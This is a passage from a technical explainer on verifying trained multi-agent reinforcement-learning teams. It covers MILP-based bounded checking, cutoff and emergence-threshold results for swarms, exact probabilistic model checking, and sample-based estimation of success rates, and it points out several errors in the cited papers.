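The calculation treats the distance x and the action a as independent. It therefore includes the case of a robot that is 4 metres away and does not move, even though the policy moves fastest at that distance. As a result, the propagated range grows at every step while the real range shrinks. More refined versions track some linear relations between the variables, which reduces the overestimate but does not always eliminate it.

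The propagated range contains every reachable state, so if the whole range satisfies a condition, the condition holds. If part of the range violates the condition, the answer is "unknown", because the violating states may be unreachable. In the paper's example, a small recurrent network always outputs 0, but the propagated upper limit is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The method can therefore prove that the output is at most 2 at step 2 but not at step 3.

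The printed algorithm also contains an error that matters for teams. To check a linear inequality over the final range, it tests only the point where every variable is at its lower limit and the point where every variable is at its upper limit. Suppose two robots' positions, x_A and x_B, each lie between 0 and 1, and the condition is x_A − x_B ≤ 0.5. The difference is 0 at both points, so the test passes, but the difference is 1 when x_A = 1 and x_B = 0. The test should use the upper limit for variables with positive coefficients and the lower limit for those with negative coefficients.

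The exact method is the recursive MILP encoding, extended to several agents. If the ranges show that a unit's input is never negative, its output equals its input, so the solver has one fewer 0-or-1 variable to decide. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

Formulas with "until" need expanding before either method can check them. The correct expansion is

p U≤k q = q or (p and X q) or (p and X p and X² q) or … or (p and X p and … and X^(k−1) p and X^k q).

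A programmer who copied the paper's first version, with its swapped arguments, would be checking "q until p".

### How far the exact method reaches

To measure speed, Hosseini and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the formula requires the craft's tilt to be below a limit at step t. These are the times for a limit of 9 degrees.

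| t | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 s | 6.7 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 437.1 s | 27.1 s | 14.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972 s | 80.4 s | 49.6 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 393.9 s | 287.4 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 2,241 s | 553.3 s |

The paper claims a roughly tenfold speed-up over the plain recursive encoding at the larger values of t, but its figures for steps 9 and 10 show a two- to fourfold speed-up. The speed-up over unrolling is far greater, about 160 times at step 5 in this table. Ranges alone were enough only in the first three steps.

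The experiment with several agents used Simple Spread, in which two or four agents try to occupy an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two recurrent layers of 8 units. The formulas were G≤t F≤t near and F≤t G≤t near, where "near" means that agent 1 is close to some landmark. The largest t tested was 9, which requires following the system for 18 steps by the earlier rule for nested bounds. The verification time grew almost exponentially with t. Both formulas concern only agent 1, so the experiment did not test any requirement on every agent or check for collisions.

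Hosseini and colleagues report that F≤t G≤t near is true and G≤t F≤t near is false, but this is impossible. If agent 1 stays near a landmark throughout one t-step window that starts by step t, then it is near a landmark at some point in every t-step window that starts by step t, because all these windows overlap. So F≤t G≤t near implies G≤t F≤t near. The text also describes the two properties in the opposite order from the formulas, which suggests that someone swapped the formulas. If so, the intended result is that agent 1 keeps coming near a landmark but doesn't stay there, which is consistent.

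### From k steps to all time

A bounded check can already prove F p or refute G p. Proving G p or refuting F p takes more work.

In a system with finitely many joint states, a deep enough bounded search can prove the unbounded property G p. The shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so in a system with n states it has at most n−1 steps. If G≤(n−1) p is true, G p is therefore true too. A depth with this guarantee is called a completeness threshold. For the three robots on 100 cells, the threshold is 999,999 steps by this argument. The length of the longest shortest route between two states is also a completeness threshold and is often far smaller, but using it requires knowing its value. For neural agents with real-valued states, no general method can compute a threshold, because such a method would decide the unbounded problem, which is undecidable.

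A loop can refute F dock, because a run that returns to an earlier joint state without docking can repeat the same steps forever. The agents' memories have to match as well as their positions, because a robot that remembers its last lap may take a different route on the next one.

The loop search printed in Hosseini and colleagues' paper can report a loop where none exists. It computes the set of undocked states reachable at each step and reports a loop if two of these sets overlap. Suppose a robot starts either 5 or 6 metres from the dock and drives 1 metre closer at each step. The possible distances are 5 and 6 at step 0, and 4 and 5 at step 1. The sets overlap at 5, so the algorithm reports that the robot may never dock, although it always does. A correct search requires two states of the same run to be equal, a constraint that is easy to add to a MILP. The paper used its search on a pendulum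 with an uncertain starting position, so if the software follows the printed version, any failures reported there need checking.

A correct search still misses failures that never repeat a state exactly. In the two-step example, a robot that starts at 4 metres moves to 2.5, 1.75, 1.375 and so on, getting closer to 1 metre without ever reaching it. If docking meant x ≤ 1, the robot would never dock, but the search would find no loop because the robot's position never repeats.

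The invariant x > 1 can settle this case. It holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, then (x + 1)/2 > 1, so it also holds at the next. The robot therefore never gets within 1 metre of the dock. To verify an invariant, the solver looks for a state that satisfies it but has a successor that does not, which requires only one step of unrolling.

The difficulty is finding a suitable invariant. Hosseini and Lomuscio try the required condition itself, which often fails. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. A robot exactly 1 metre away and driving at the wall satisfies the condition now but not at the next step, so the condition is not an invariant. The system may still be safe, because the policy may never bring the robot into that state. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Proving safety in this case requires a stronger condition that also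 limits the robot's speed near the wall.

The 2025 verifier searches for invariants in two ways, neither of which is certain to finish. The first collects the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on until another step adds no new states. The second starts with every conceivable state and applies the step function repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the requirement.

Hosseini and colleagues tested these searches on a cart that has to balance a pole, with a maximum depth of 9. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the verifier proved that the pole's angle never exceeds 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees, taking under 12 seconds for each limit. However, the formula as printed limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy that part of the formula.

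The results for a single layer of 32 units are harder to interpret. The verifier proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds, which implies all the looser limits. It still ran out of time on 6 and 18 degrees because it checks each limit from scratch. The 9-degree check stopped at depth 8 with no invariant marked. Under the algorithm's rules, that outcome means the limit was violated, which would contradict the proof for 4.5 degrees. Either the mark is missing from the table or one of the two results is wrong.

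### The cost of covering every run

Solving time depends more on the number of 0-or-1 variables than on the number of constraints. In the aircraft experiment, the single program grew only from 3,190 constraints at k = 1 to 22,116 at k = 6. There can be one 0-or-1 variable for each unit, agent and step. The Lunar Lander policy has 64 recurrent units and so up to 640 such variables over 10 steps. Four Simple Spread agents, with 16 units each, have up to 1,152 over 18 steps. Each additional variable can double the number of combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but their number can still grow exponentially with the product of the number of agents, the size of their networks and the step bound.

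Exact answers also depend on the solver's arithmetic. Akintunde and colleagues used their solver's default setting, which treats a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most one millionth. A verdict that depends on a smaller margin is unreliable.

The method also needs equations for the environment. The pendulum and the other single-agent environments in the 2025 experiments involve trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. Their proofs therefore apply to the approximations, and small errors at each step can add up over a run. For a proof to hold for the original system, the model has to allow the next state to lie anywhere within the approximation error, which enlarges the reachable set at every step. Counterexamples are easier to check, since an engineer can replay one in the original simulator to see whether the failure occurs.

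In a warehouse, the environment may include people whose movements nobody can describe exactly. The modeller can let them move in any way up to a maximum speed, but then the solver will probably find a run in which someone steps in front of a robot at the worst possible moment. To rule out such runs, the modeller has to add assumptions about how people behave, and the proof then doesn't cover anyone who breaks those assumptions.

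## Results that hold for any number of agents

Every program in the previous section contained a fixed number of agents. A proof that 5 robots all dock within 5 steps does not by itself establish anything about 50 robots. If the dock admits one robot per step, the requirement can hold for 5 robots but must fail for 6. A larger team can also succeed where a smaller one fails, for example if a crate takes 6 robots to push. Checking each team size separately would never finish, because there is always a larger team.

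One way to verify a property for any number of agents is to find a cutoff, a team size such that checking teams up to that size is enough to decide whether the property holds for all teams. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, notes that no algorithm can decide this for every system, and that some systems have no cutoff. In many of these, the number of times a cycle of behaviour can repeat depends on the exact number of agents. Proofs for every team size therefore need restrictions on how the agents can affect one another.

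### Earlier results for programmed agents

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 model is restrictive enough that the cutoff equals the number of agent variables in the formula. In their example, robots move along separate tracks, and each robot has a position sensor that may be off by one place. A robot's next state depends only on its own action. The earlier property about what a halted robot knows has two agent variables, so checking two robots is enough.

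This check took under 0.1 seconds. Checking larger teams directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and the check for 90 robots exceeded the one-hour limit. But this logic has no step bounds.

Some properties hold only for large enough teams. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), define an emergence threshold as a team size t such that the property holds for every team of t or more agents. Any number above a threshold is also a threshold, so a procedure may return one that is larger than necessary. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also point out that larger teams don't always do better, since a simple rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins.

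Their procedure computes a number of agents beyond which the verdict no longer changes, so one check at that size is enough. They applied it to robots that try to gather on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, and checked whether every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The computed size was 16, and they report that the property fails there, so it also fails for every larger swarm.

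### Learned agents built from one template

Kouvaros and colleagues extended this approach to learned agents in 2024. All agents are copies of one template and start in the same state. At each step:

- A programmed rule lists the actions that an agent's current percept allows, and the agent takes one of them.
- The agent updates its private state, such as its health, using its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions that the agents have just taken.
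- A neural network computes the agent's next percept from its own state and the state of the environment.

Because each agent receives the set of actions taken, it can observe which actions occurred but not how many agents took each one. For example, every agent receives the set {guard, rest} whether one agent guards and four rest or three guard and two rest.

The logic is a bounded version of CTL. It builds formulas from indexed propositions, such as alive_v, using "and", "or", AX^k ("on all runs, after k steps") and EX^k ("on some run, after k steps"). Each formula checked begins with "for all v_1, …, v_m" and then uses only A or only E.

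The proof requires that agents cannot count how many of them take each action. Given any run of a team, add an agent that copies everything agent 1 does. The copy starts in the same state as agent 1 and receives the same information, so its state always matches agent 1's. It adds no new action to the set of actions taken, so the other agents behave as before. The original members can therefore carry out the same run in a team with one more agent. The argument fails for a dock that admits one robot per step, because the copy would take another robot's turn.

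Adding agents can thus create new runs but cannot remove old ones. So an "all runs" formula that fails for one team also fails for every larger team, and a "some run" formula that holds for one team also holds for every larger team.

### The reduction step by step

The procedure replaces the variables v_1, …, v_m with agents 1 to m. Since the agents are identical, swapping their names turns any possible run into another possible run, so if agents 7 and 12 can violate the property, agents 1 and 2 can violate it in the same way. With a hundred robots and two variables, checking one pair therefore covers all 9,900 ordered pairs.

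This step requires the variables to refer to different agents. It can fail if they refer to the same one, which the 2024 definition allows. For example, "On some run, v_1 has health 1 and v_2 has health 3 after one step" may be true of two agents, but it is false if both variables refer to the same agent, since an agent cannot have two health values at once.

A single "zero-one agent" represents every agent except the m named ones. Its state is the set of individual states that at least one of the agents it represents is in. For example, if some have health 1 and the rest have health 3, its state is {1, 3}, regardless of how many agents there are. At each step, agents in the same individual state may all take the same action or take different ones. The m named agents, the zero-one agent and the environment form the abstract system.

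Every run of a team with at least m+1 agents becomes a run of the abstract system if we ignore how many agents are in each state. Conversely, a large enough team can reproduce every abstract run up to the formula's temporal depth. Suppose each agent has at most two actions and the depth is k. Then 2^k agents can split in half at every step and still have at least one agent in each group after k steps, so m + 2^k agents are always enough. This number grows with k, which is one reason the result needs a step bound.

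For an "all runs" formula, Kouvaros and colleagues check the abstract system and the team of m agents. The formula holds for every team size exactly when it holds in both. For a "some run" formula, they find the smallest team size n that can reproduce the abstract system's behaviour up to the required depth, then check every size from m to n. If the formula holds at n, then n is an emergence threshold; otherwise, no threshold exists.

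The copying argument, which is also one of their theorems, makes some of these checks unnecessary. If an "all runs" formula holds for larger teams, it also holds for m agents, so the abstract check is sufficient. Such a property either holds at every size or fails from some size onwards, so it never requires a minimum of more than m agents. A "some run" formula holds at every size exactly when it holds for m agents. If it fails for m agents, we can add agents until it holds, or stop at n if it never does.

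### The guarding game by hand

In the earlier guarding game, agents start with health 2, guarding costs 1, guarded rest gains 1, and an unguarded step costs everyone 2.

If two agents both rest, they die at step 1, so "every agent is alive after one step on all runs" is false. But each agent is alive after one step on some run, such as one where it guards. Both results also hold for larger teams, by the copying argument.

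| Formula | 1 agent | 2 agents | Any larger team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀v AX^1 alive_v | false | false | false |
| ∀v EX^1 alive_v | true | true | true |
| ∀v EX^2 alive_v | false | true | true |

The last formula has an emergence threshold of 2. A single agent can guard once, but it then has to rest unguarded and dies, while two agents can take turns guarding.

The abstract system also shows why the first formula fails. Agent 1 has health 2 and the zero-one agent's state is {2}. If every agent rests, agent 1's health drops to 0 and the zero-one agent's state becomes {0}. For every team of two or more agents, this represents a run in which everyone dies.

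### Experiments with a trained network

Kouvaros and colleagues trained one network, shared by four agents, on a harsher version of the game. Guarding lowered an agent's health by 2, resting raised it by 1, and it fell by 3 if the colony was unguarded. Health could not exceed 4, and under the template's rule each agent started with health 3. The network had two hidden layers of four ReLU units. It took the agent's health as input and output estimated values for resting and guarding.

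The "some run" property was that any two agents can both be alive after k steps. The table gives the verdicts and the MILP-based checker's running times.

| Team size | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | true, 0.09 s | false, 1.46 s | false, 5.49 s | false, 61.47 s |
| 3 | true, 0.13 s | true, 0.30 s | true, 0.52 s | true, 133.28 s |
| 4 | true, 0.53 s | true, 1.19 s | true, 2.31 s | true, 4.28 s |
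| 5 | true, 1.15 s | true, 3.41 s | true, 17.74 s | true, 95.83 s |
| 6 | true, 5.09 s | true, 17.58 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The emergence threshold is 2 for k = 2 and 3 for the larger bounds. The size n needed to reproduce the abstract system was the same in each case. For k = 5, the splitting argument gives 34 agents, far more than the 3 needed. Kouvaros and colleagues do not explain how they computed n or how long it took.

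The threshold of 3 follows from the rules of the game. With two agents, both survive two steps only if they take turns guarding, which leaves each with health 2. Whoever guards next dies, and if neither guards, both die. With three agents, each can rest for two steps after guarding, which restores the 2 units it lost. The table shows a possible rota for agents A, B and C, assuming the network allows an agent with health 3 or 4 to guard.

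| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that has just guarded | – | C | A | B | A | C |
| Health of A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Health of B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Health of C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The state at step 5 is the same as at step 2, so the agents could continue this way forever.

The "all runs" property required two or three named agents to all be alive after k steps. It failed at k = 1 because every agent may rest at the start and die. This run is possible however the network is trained, because the template starts every agent as a volunteer and the programmed rule lets a volunteer either guard or rest.

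Making volunteers guard would not save the colony either. Identical agents with identical health would all guard at once, drop to health 1 and die at the next step. The agents need free choices to take turns, but the "some run" result shows only that suitable choices exist, not that the agents would make them.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, say that checking times grow exponentially with the number of agents. The six-agent row supports their case for avoiding large teams, but the growth is uneven. At k = 5, checking three agents took about 30 times as long as checking four. The abstract system is also slow to check. With three named agents, the check took 2,197 seconds at k = 5 and more than an hour at k = 3 and k = 6.

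### Agents that choose at random

If agents choose at random, a threshold on the number of agents can guarantee a probability of success. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), study programmed agents that also observe only the set of actions. In a large enough team, some agent will almost certainly take each action that could occur. They assume in their abstract system that all these actions occur, then calculate how many agents are needed to make this likely enough.

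The test case is a team of simulated ants that spread over a wrapped grid by moving towards less-visited cells. All the ants start in one corner, and each move takes three steps: marking the cell, looking around and moving. The table gives the smallest k for which a large enough team visits every cell within k steps, and the computed thresholds for two required probabilities.

| Grid | Smallest k | Ants for 25 percent | Ants for 99 percent |
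|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 16 | 51 |
| 5 × 5 | 13 | 70 | 183 |
| 10 × 10 | 31 | timed out | not reported |

These bounds are the shortest possible. The farthest cell on the 3 × 3 grid is two moves away, so an ant needs six steps to reach it and one more to mark it. Raising the required probability takes more ants but not more steps. The ant thresholds may be larger than necessary, because the calculation requires at least one ant on every possible path.

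Lomuscio and Pirovano report in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that, without a bound on the number of steps, checking every team size is undecidable in general, and they give a procedure that settles only some cases.

### What the result for learned agents leaves out

The 2024 model cannot represent agents that count their neighbours, such as a robot that slows down when three others are near, because a set of actions does not record how many agents performed each one. The framework of De Masellis and Goranko, whose agents have no neural networks, uses such counts in conditions built from addition and comparison of whole numbers. It can therefore represent a majority vote, which depends on how many agents cast each vote.

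The copying argument also rules out a common safety requirement, that no two robots are ever in a corridor together. If a robot can enter the corridor on some run, then with one more robot in the team, a copy can enter with it. The requirement can therefore hold for every team size only if no robot ever enters. Collision avoidance has the same problem, because all the drones start in the same place if position is part of an agent's state.

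The 2024 result also does not cover mixed teams, because it uses only one template and two robots with separately trained networks would need two. Kouvaros describes extensions to several roles for programmed agents, and methods for finding the largest proportion of faulty agents that a programmed swarm can tolerate. A modeller might represent a mixed team of learned agents by letting each agent choose a role in its first step, but the check would then cover every possible mixture, including teams that nobody would deploy.

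The result also applies only to copies of one fixed network. If engineers retrain the policy for a team of 50, they have a new template and must repeat the check.

Later work on neural agents has taken other directions. The 2025 verifier of Hosseini and colleagues works only for a fixed number of agents. In *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gutierrez (2026) proposes a game-theoretic model of agents that combine neural evaluation with symbolic strategic reasoning, and says the formal foundations of such systems are still limited.

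## The probability of success within k steps, computed exactly or estimated from samples

An exhaustive check returns the same result for a team that misses its deadline once in a million runs and a team that misses it every other run. If the probabilities in the environment are known, an algorithm can compute the team's probability of meeting the deadline. If they are unknown or there are too many joint states for an exact computation, a tester can estimate that probability from repeated runs.

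### Fixed policies in a random environment

Once training has fixed every policy, all that remains open is chance, in the environment and perhaps in the policies. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that the environment moves from joint state s to s′ when the agents take joint action a, and π_i(a_i | s) for the probability that agent i chooses a_i in s. If the agents draw their actions independently, the team moves from s to s′ with probability

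P(s, s′) = Σ_a π_1(a_1 | s) · … · π_n(a_n | s) · T(s, a, s′).

These numbers define a Markov chain. With deterministic policies, the sum has only one term. The next state may depend only on the present joint state, which includes the contents of the agents' memories. (Where the environment has choices without probabilities, a checker computes the highest and lowest probability over those choices.)

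PCTL, the probabilistic logic introduced earlier, can express requirements on such a chain. *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) describes it as CTL with probability operators in place of the path quantifiers. For example, P≥0.95 (F≤6 dock_A) means that robot A docks within 6 steps with probability at least 0.95. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that leaving out the threshold turns the formula into a query for the probability itself. If that probability is 0.82, the requirement holds for every threshold up to 0.82 and fails for every higher one.

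With a step bound and finitely many states, a property holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on all possible runs. A run that misses the deadline does so within k steps, and every possible sequence of k steps has a positive probability, so if such a run is possible, the probability of success is below 1. Without a bound, the two conditions can differ. A robot that slips with probability 0.5 at each docking attempt eventually docks with probability 1, although a run in which it slips forever is possible.

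### Working back from the deadline

Let x_j(s) be the probability that p U≤j q holds from state s, where j is the number of steps left. Then:

- x_j(s) = 1 if q holds in s.
- x_j(s) = 0 if q does not hold in s and either j = 0 or p does not hold in s.
- x_j(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · x_(j−1)(s′) otherwise.

For F≤k q, p is simply "true". The calculation starts with no steps left and works back to k.

Suppose robots A and B must pass through a corridor that admits one robot at a time. A coin toss decides which goes first. At each step, the robot whose turn it is gets through with probability 0.5, and otherwise tries again at the next step. Once it is through, the other robot starts trying. The table gives the probability that A gets through within the remaining steps.

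| Present state | 0 steps left | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A is trying | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B is trying, A is waiting | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last entry is 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.5, because B either gets through now, which leaves A trying with 2 steps left, or fails, which leaves A waiting with 2 steps left. A is equally likely to start in either of the bottom two rows, so it gets through within 3 steps with probability (0.875 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6875. By symmetry, B has the same probability of getting through within 3 steps.

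The same column gives both team probabilities. At least one robot is through with probability 0.875, which is the probability that the robot that went first is through. The probability that both are through is 0.5, because the robot that waited is always the last one through.

In matrix form, the recursion repeatedly multiplies a vector by the chain's transition matrix. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* first make the goal states absorbing, so the chain stays in them once it arrives. Without this change, the calculation would give the probability of being at the dock at step k, and a robot that docked at step 2 and then left would count as a failure. States that can no longer satisfy the formula become absorbing too.

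The running time grows linearly with the bound. Three robots on 100 cells have a million joint positions. If each position has eight possible successors, a bound of 50 takes about 400 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The unbounded formula needs a different method, which *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) gives as solving a system of linear equations.

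Some team formulas need a larger state. The recursion handles F≤k ∀i dock_i directly, because whether all the robots are at the dock together can be read from a single joint state. "Each robot docks within k steps, perhaps at different steps" depends on which robots have already docked, so the modeller has to add a yes-or-no record for each robot. This can multiply the number of states by 2^n for n robots. The corridor example doesn't need these records because a robot that has passed through never goes back.

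### "Each robot probably" and "probably every robot"

A probability threshold and an agent quantifier can stand in either order, and the corridor gives different verdicts for the two orders.

| Formula | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ∀i P≥0.6 (F≤3 through_i) | 0.6875 for each robot | true |
| P≥0.6 (∀i F≤3 through_i) | 0.5 | false |
| ∃i P≥0.8 (F≤3 through_i) | 0.6875 for each robot | false |
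| P≥0.8 (∃i F≤3 through_i) | 0.875 | true |

With ∀i outside the probability operator, each robot may fail as often as the probability bound allows, and different robots may fail on different runs. If ∀i is inside, a run counts as a success only when every robot succeeds on that run, so this formula is at least as strong. For ∃i, the formula with the quantifier outside is stronger, because it requires one particular robot to meet the probability bound.

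A tester who measures each robot separately can correctly report that each reaches the far side in time on 69 percent of runs. But both robots arrive in time on only half the runs, and that is the figure a manager who needs both of them there should use.

### What individual probabilities imply for the team

Suppose agent i succeeds with probability p_i, and nothing more is known about how the agents affect one another. Then

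p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p_i,

the largest p_i ≤ P(some agent succeeds) ≤ p_1 + … + p_n,

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The lower limit for "all" comes from the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities.

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the probability that all three succeed depends on how their failures overlap. It is 0.85 if no two agents fail on the same run, because 15 percent of runs then contain a failure, and 0.95 if they always fail together. The probability that at least one agent succeeds ranges from 0.95 to 1.

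Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, which is correct only if the agents succeed or fail independently. As noted earlier, they rarely do. The error can go in either direction even within one system, as in the corridor example.

| k | Each robot is through | Both are through | Product of the individual figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
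| 3 | 0.6875 | 0.5 | 0.473 |

At k = 1, one robot's success rules out the other's, so multiplying their individual success probabilities overestimates the probability that both succeed. By k = 3, multiplying underestimates it, mainly because a robot that gets through early leaves time for the other. The exact match at k = 2 is a coincidence.

The bounds weaken quickly as the team grows. Twenty agents at 0.95 each could all succeed with any probability from 0 to 0.95. To guarantee 0.95 for the whole team from individual figures alone, each of the twenty would need 0.9975. (A later section applies the union bound to a learned drone team.)

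The lower limit also does not cover a rendezvous, since robots that each visit the dock in time may never be there together.

Marzari and colleagues write that, when agents act on their own observations, the worst-performing agent determines the safety of the system. This is correct for a yes-or-no verdict on a requirement that each agent must meet separately, since the team is safe if its worst agent is. But the worst agent's probability of success is only an upper limit on the team's.

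### Exact checking of trained teams

In 2025, Gross used exact checking on trained agents in turn-based games. His tool, COOL-MC, starts from one initial state, gets an action from the network of the agent whose turn it is, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability on the finished chain.

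The four kinds of game were a Pokémon battle between two agents, a betting game (a "multi-armed bandit") with up to 100 or more agents, tic-tac-toe with a 10 percent chance that a move fails, and a coin hunt for three agents on a four-by-four grid.

| Game | Query | Probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, full battle | agent 1 wins | – | – | over 24 hours |
| Pokémon, 20 health points | agent 1 uses its healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
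| Pokémon, 5 health points | agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Betting, 25 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 5 s |
| Betting, 100 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | agent 2 marks three given cells | 1 | 18 | 0.5 s |
| Coin hunt | a collision occurs | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |

None of these queries has a step bound, though the logic Gross defines allows one. Adding a bound would be easy. The checker would then need only the states within k steps of the start, which might make longer battles feasible to check.

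The chains are small because the policies are fixed. Gross compares his method with a check of the whole game, which ran out of memory on the 20-point Pokémon battle at 31.5 million states and could handle at most 23 agents in the betting game. The whole-game check keeps every action an agent could take because it computes the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Since this is a harder problem than evaluating fixed policies, the comparison shows how much fixing the policies saves, not which method is more efficient at the same task.

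Querying the networks seems to take most of the time. The betting game took about 0.1 seconds per state with 25 agents and about 3 seconds with 100. The method requires a model of the environment in the PRISM language, and agents that see the full state and have no memory.

If a policy chooses actions at random, the tool replaces it with one that always takes the most probable action, which can change the result. Suppose two robots face each other at a corridor, and each enters with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. The probability that exactly one enters is 0.48 at each step, so one of them soon gets through. After the replacement, both enter at every step, so neither gets through.

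The tic-tac-toe result needs a correction. Gross concludes that agent 2 marks the three cells in a specific order, and his formula has the shape

((cell 10 is blank U agent 2 has cell 10) U agent 2 has cell 12) U agent 2 has cell 11.

The formula does not enforce the order 10, 12, 11. Marks are permanent, so the innermost part is already true at the start if agent 2 gets cell 10 later, and the middle part works the same way. Any run in which agent 2 ends up with all three cells satisfies the formula, even if it takes cell 11 first. Enforcing the order requires two separate conditions, that agent 2 does not have cell 12 until it has cell 10, and that it does not have cell 11 until it has cell 12.

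Gross (2026) applied the same tools to small networks whose weights a language model had written. In one case, a revision raised the network's agreement with optimal choices to 98.4 percent of the states in a dataset, but the new network violated a fuel-safety requirement that the old one had met. Accuracy per decision is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of success over a whole run, since a few wrong choices may occur in states that most runs pass through.

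### Estimating the probability from runs

Simulation works without a list of states or known probabilities. For each run, the tester draws a new starting state, runs the team for as many steps as the formula covers, and records whether the formula was true. The estimated probability of success is the share of runs in which it was true.

How many runs are enough? Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent runs, a true rate p and a measured rate p̂,

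P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, which gives these numbers:

| Margin of error | Runs |
|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 185 |
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 |
| ±0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the state space, the number of agents or the step bound, which affect only how long each run takes. Making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. If the requirement is P≥0.95 and the measured rate is 0.955 ± 0.01, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes values below 0.95.

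The same 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the whole curve of success rates over k that an earlier section recommended. For F≤k p, the curve is the distribution of the step at which p first holds, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for the largest error anywhere on the curve as for the error at a single k.

If a tester expects no failures, far fewer runs are enough. A team that fails on at least 1 percent of runs completes n runs without a failure with probability at most 0.99^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. So after 299 runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the team fails on less than 1 percent of runs. For a rate of 0.1 percent, the number of runs needed is 2,995. In general, it is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

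The rule often rejects teams that are only somewhat better than the limit. A team with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent completes 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time, and a team with a rate of 0.1 percent does so 74 percent of the time.

### Stopping early

A test plan that allows no failures needs 299 runs and one that allows a single failure needs 473, but the tester must choose between them before starting. A tester who plans for 299 runs and extends to 473 after one failure gives the team two chances to pass. A team with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent then passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

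Sequential tests build the option of stopping into the calculation. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a failure rate of 0.5 percent is acceptable, 2 percent is not, and the chance of a wrong verdict in either case should be about 5 percent. The tester keeps a score that starts at 0:

- A failure adds ln(0.02/0.005) ≈ 1.386, because failures are four times as likely at the higher rate.
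- A clean run subtracts ln(0.995/0.98) ≈ 0.0152.
- The test rejects the team if the score reaches ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94.

A team without failures passes after 194 runs, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 91 clean runs. Three failures in the first 82 runs lead to rejection. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs more than 500 runs. The sequential test does not guarantee those error rates for teams whose true failure rate is between 0.5 and 2 percent. Bringing these two limits closer together narrows that range but requires more runs, so the choice must balance the two.

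### Runs are the samples, not agents

A hundred runs of a five-robot team give 100 independent samples, although they contain 500 robot histories. If a jammed door delays all five robots, one chance event appears five times in the data. Counting it as five independent events makes the margin of error look less than half as wide as it really is. The steps within a run are not independent samples either, and repeating a run with the same starting state and random seed adds no information.

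To test a claim about the team, the tester should record whether each run satisfies the team formula. This directly measures how often every robot is on time, without assuming anything about how the robots' failures coincide.

Separate claims about each of five robots need a correction, because the chance that at least one of five 95 percent confidence intervals misses the true rate can be as high as 25 percent. By the union bound, raising each interval to 99 percent confidence keeps that chance within 5 percent, but it increases the number of runs needed for a margin of ±0.01 from 18,445 to 26,492. All five estimates can use the same runs, because the union bound does not require independence.

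Testing the team formula can make this correction unnecessary. If no robot fails in 299 runs, the probability that at least one robot fails in a run is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. No single robot can have a higher failure probability than the team, so the same test establishes this bound for every robot.

### Agents with memory

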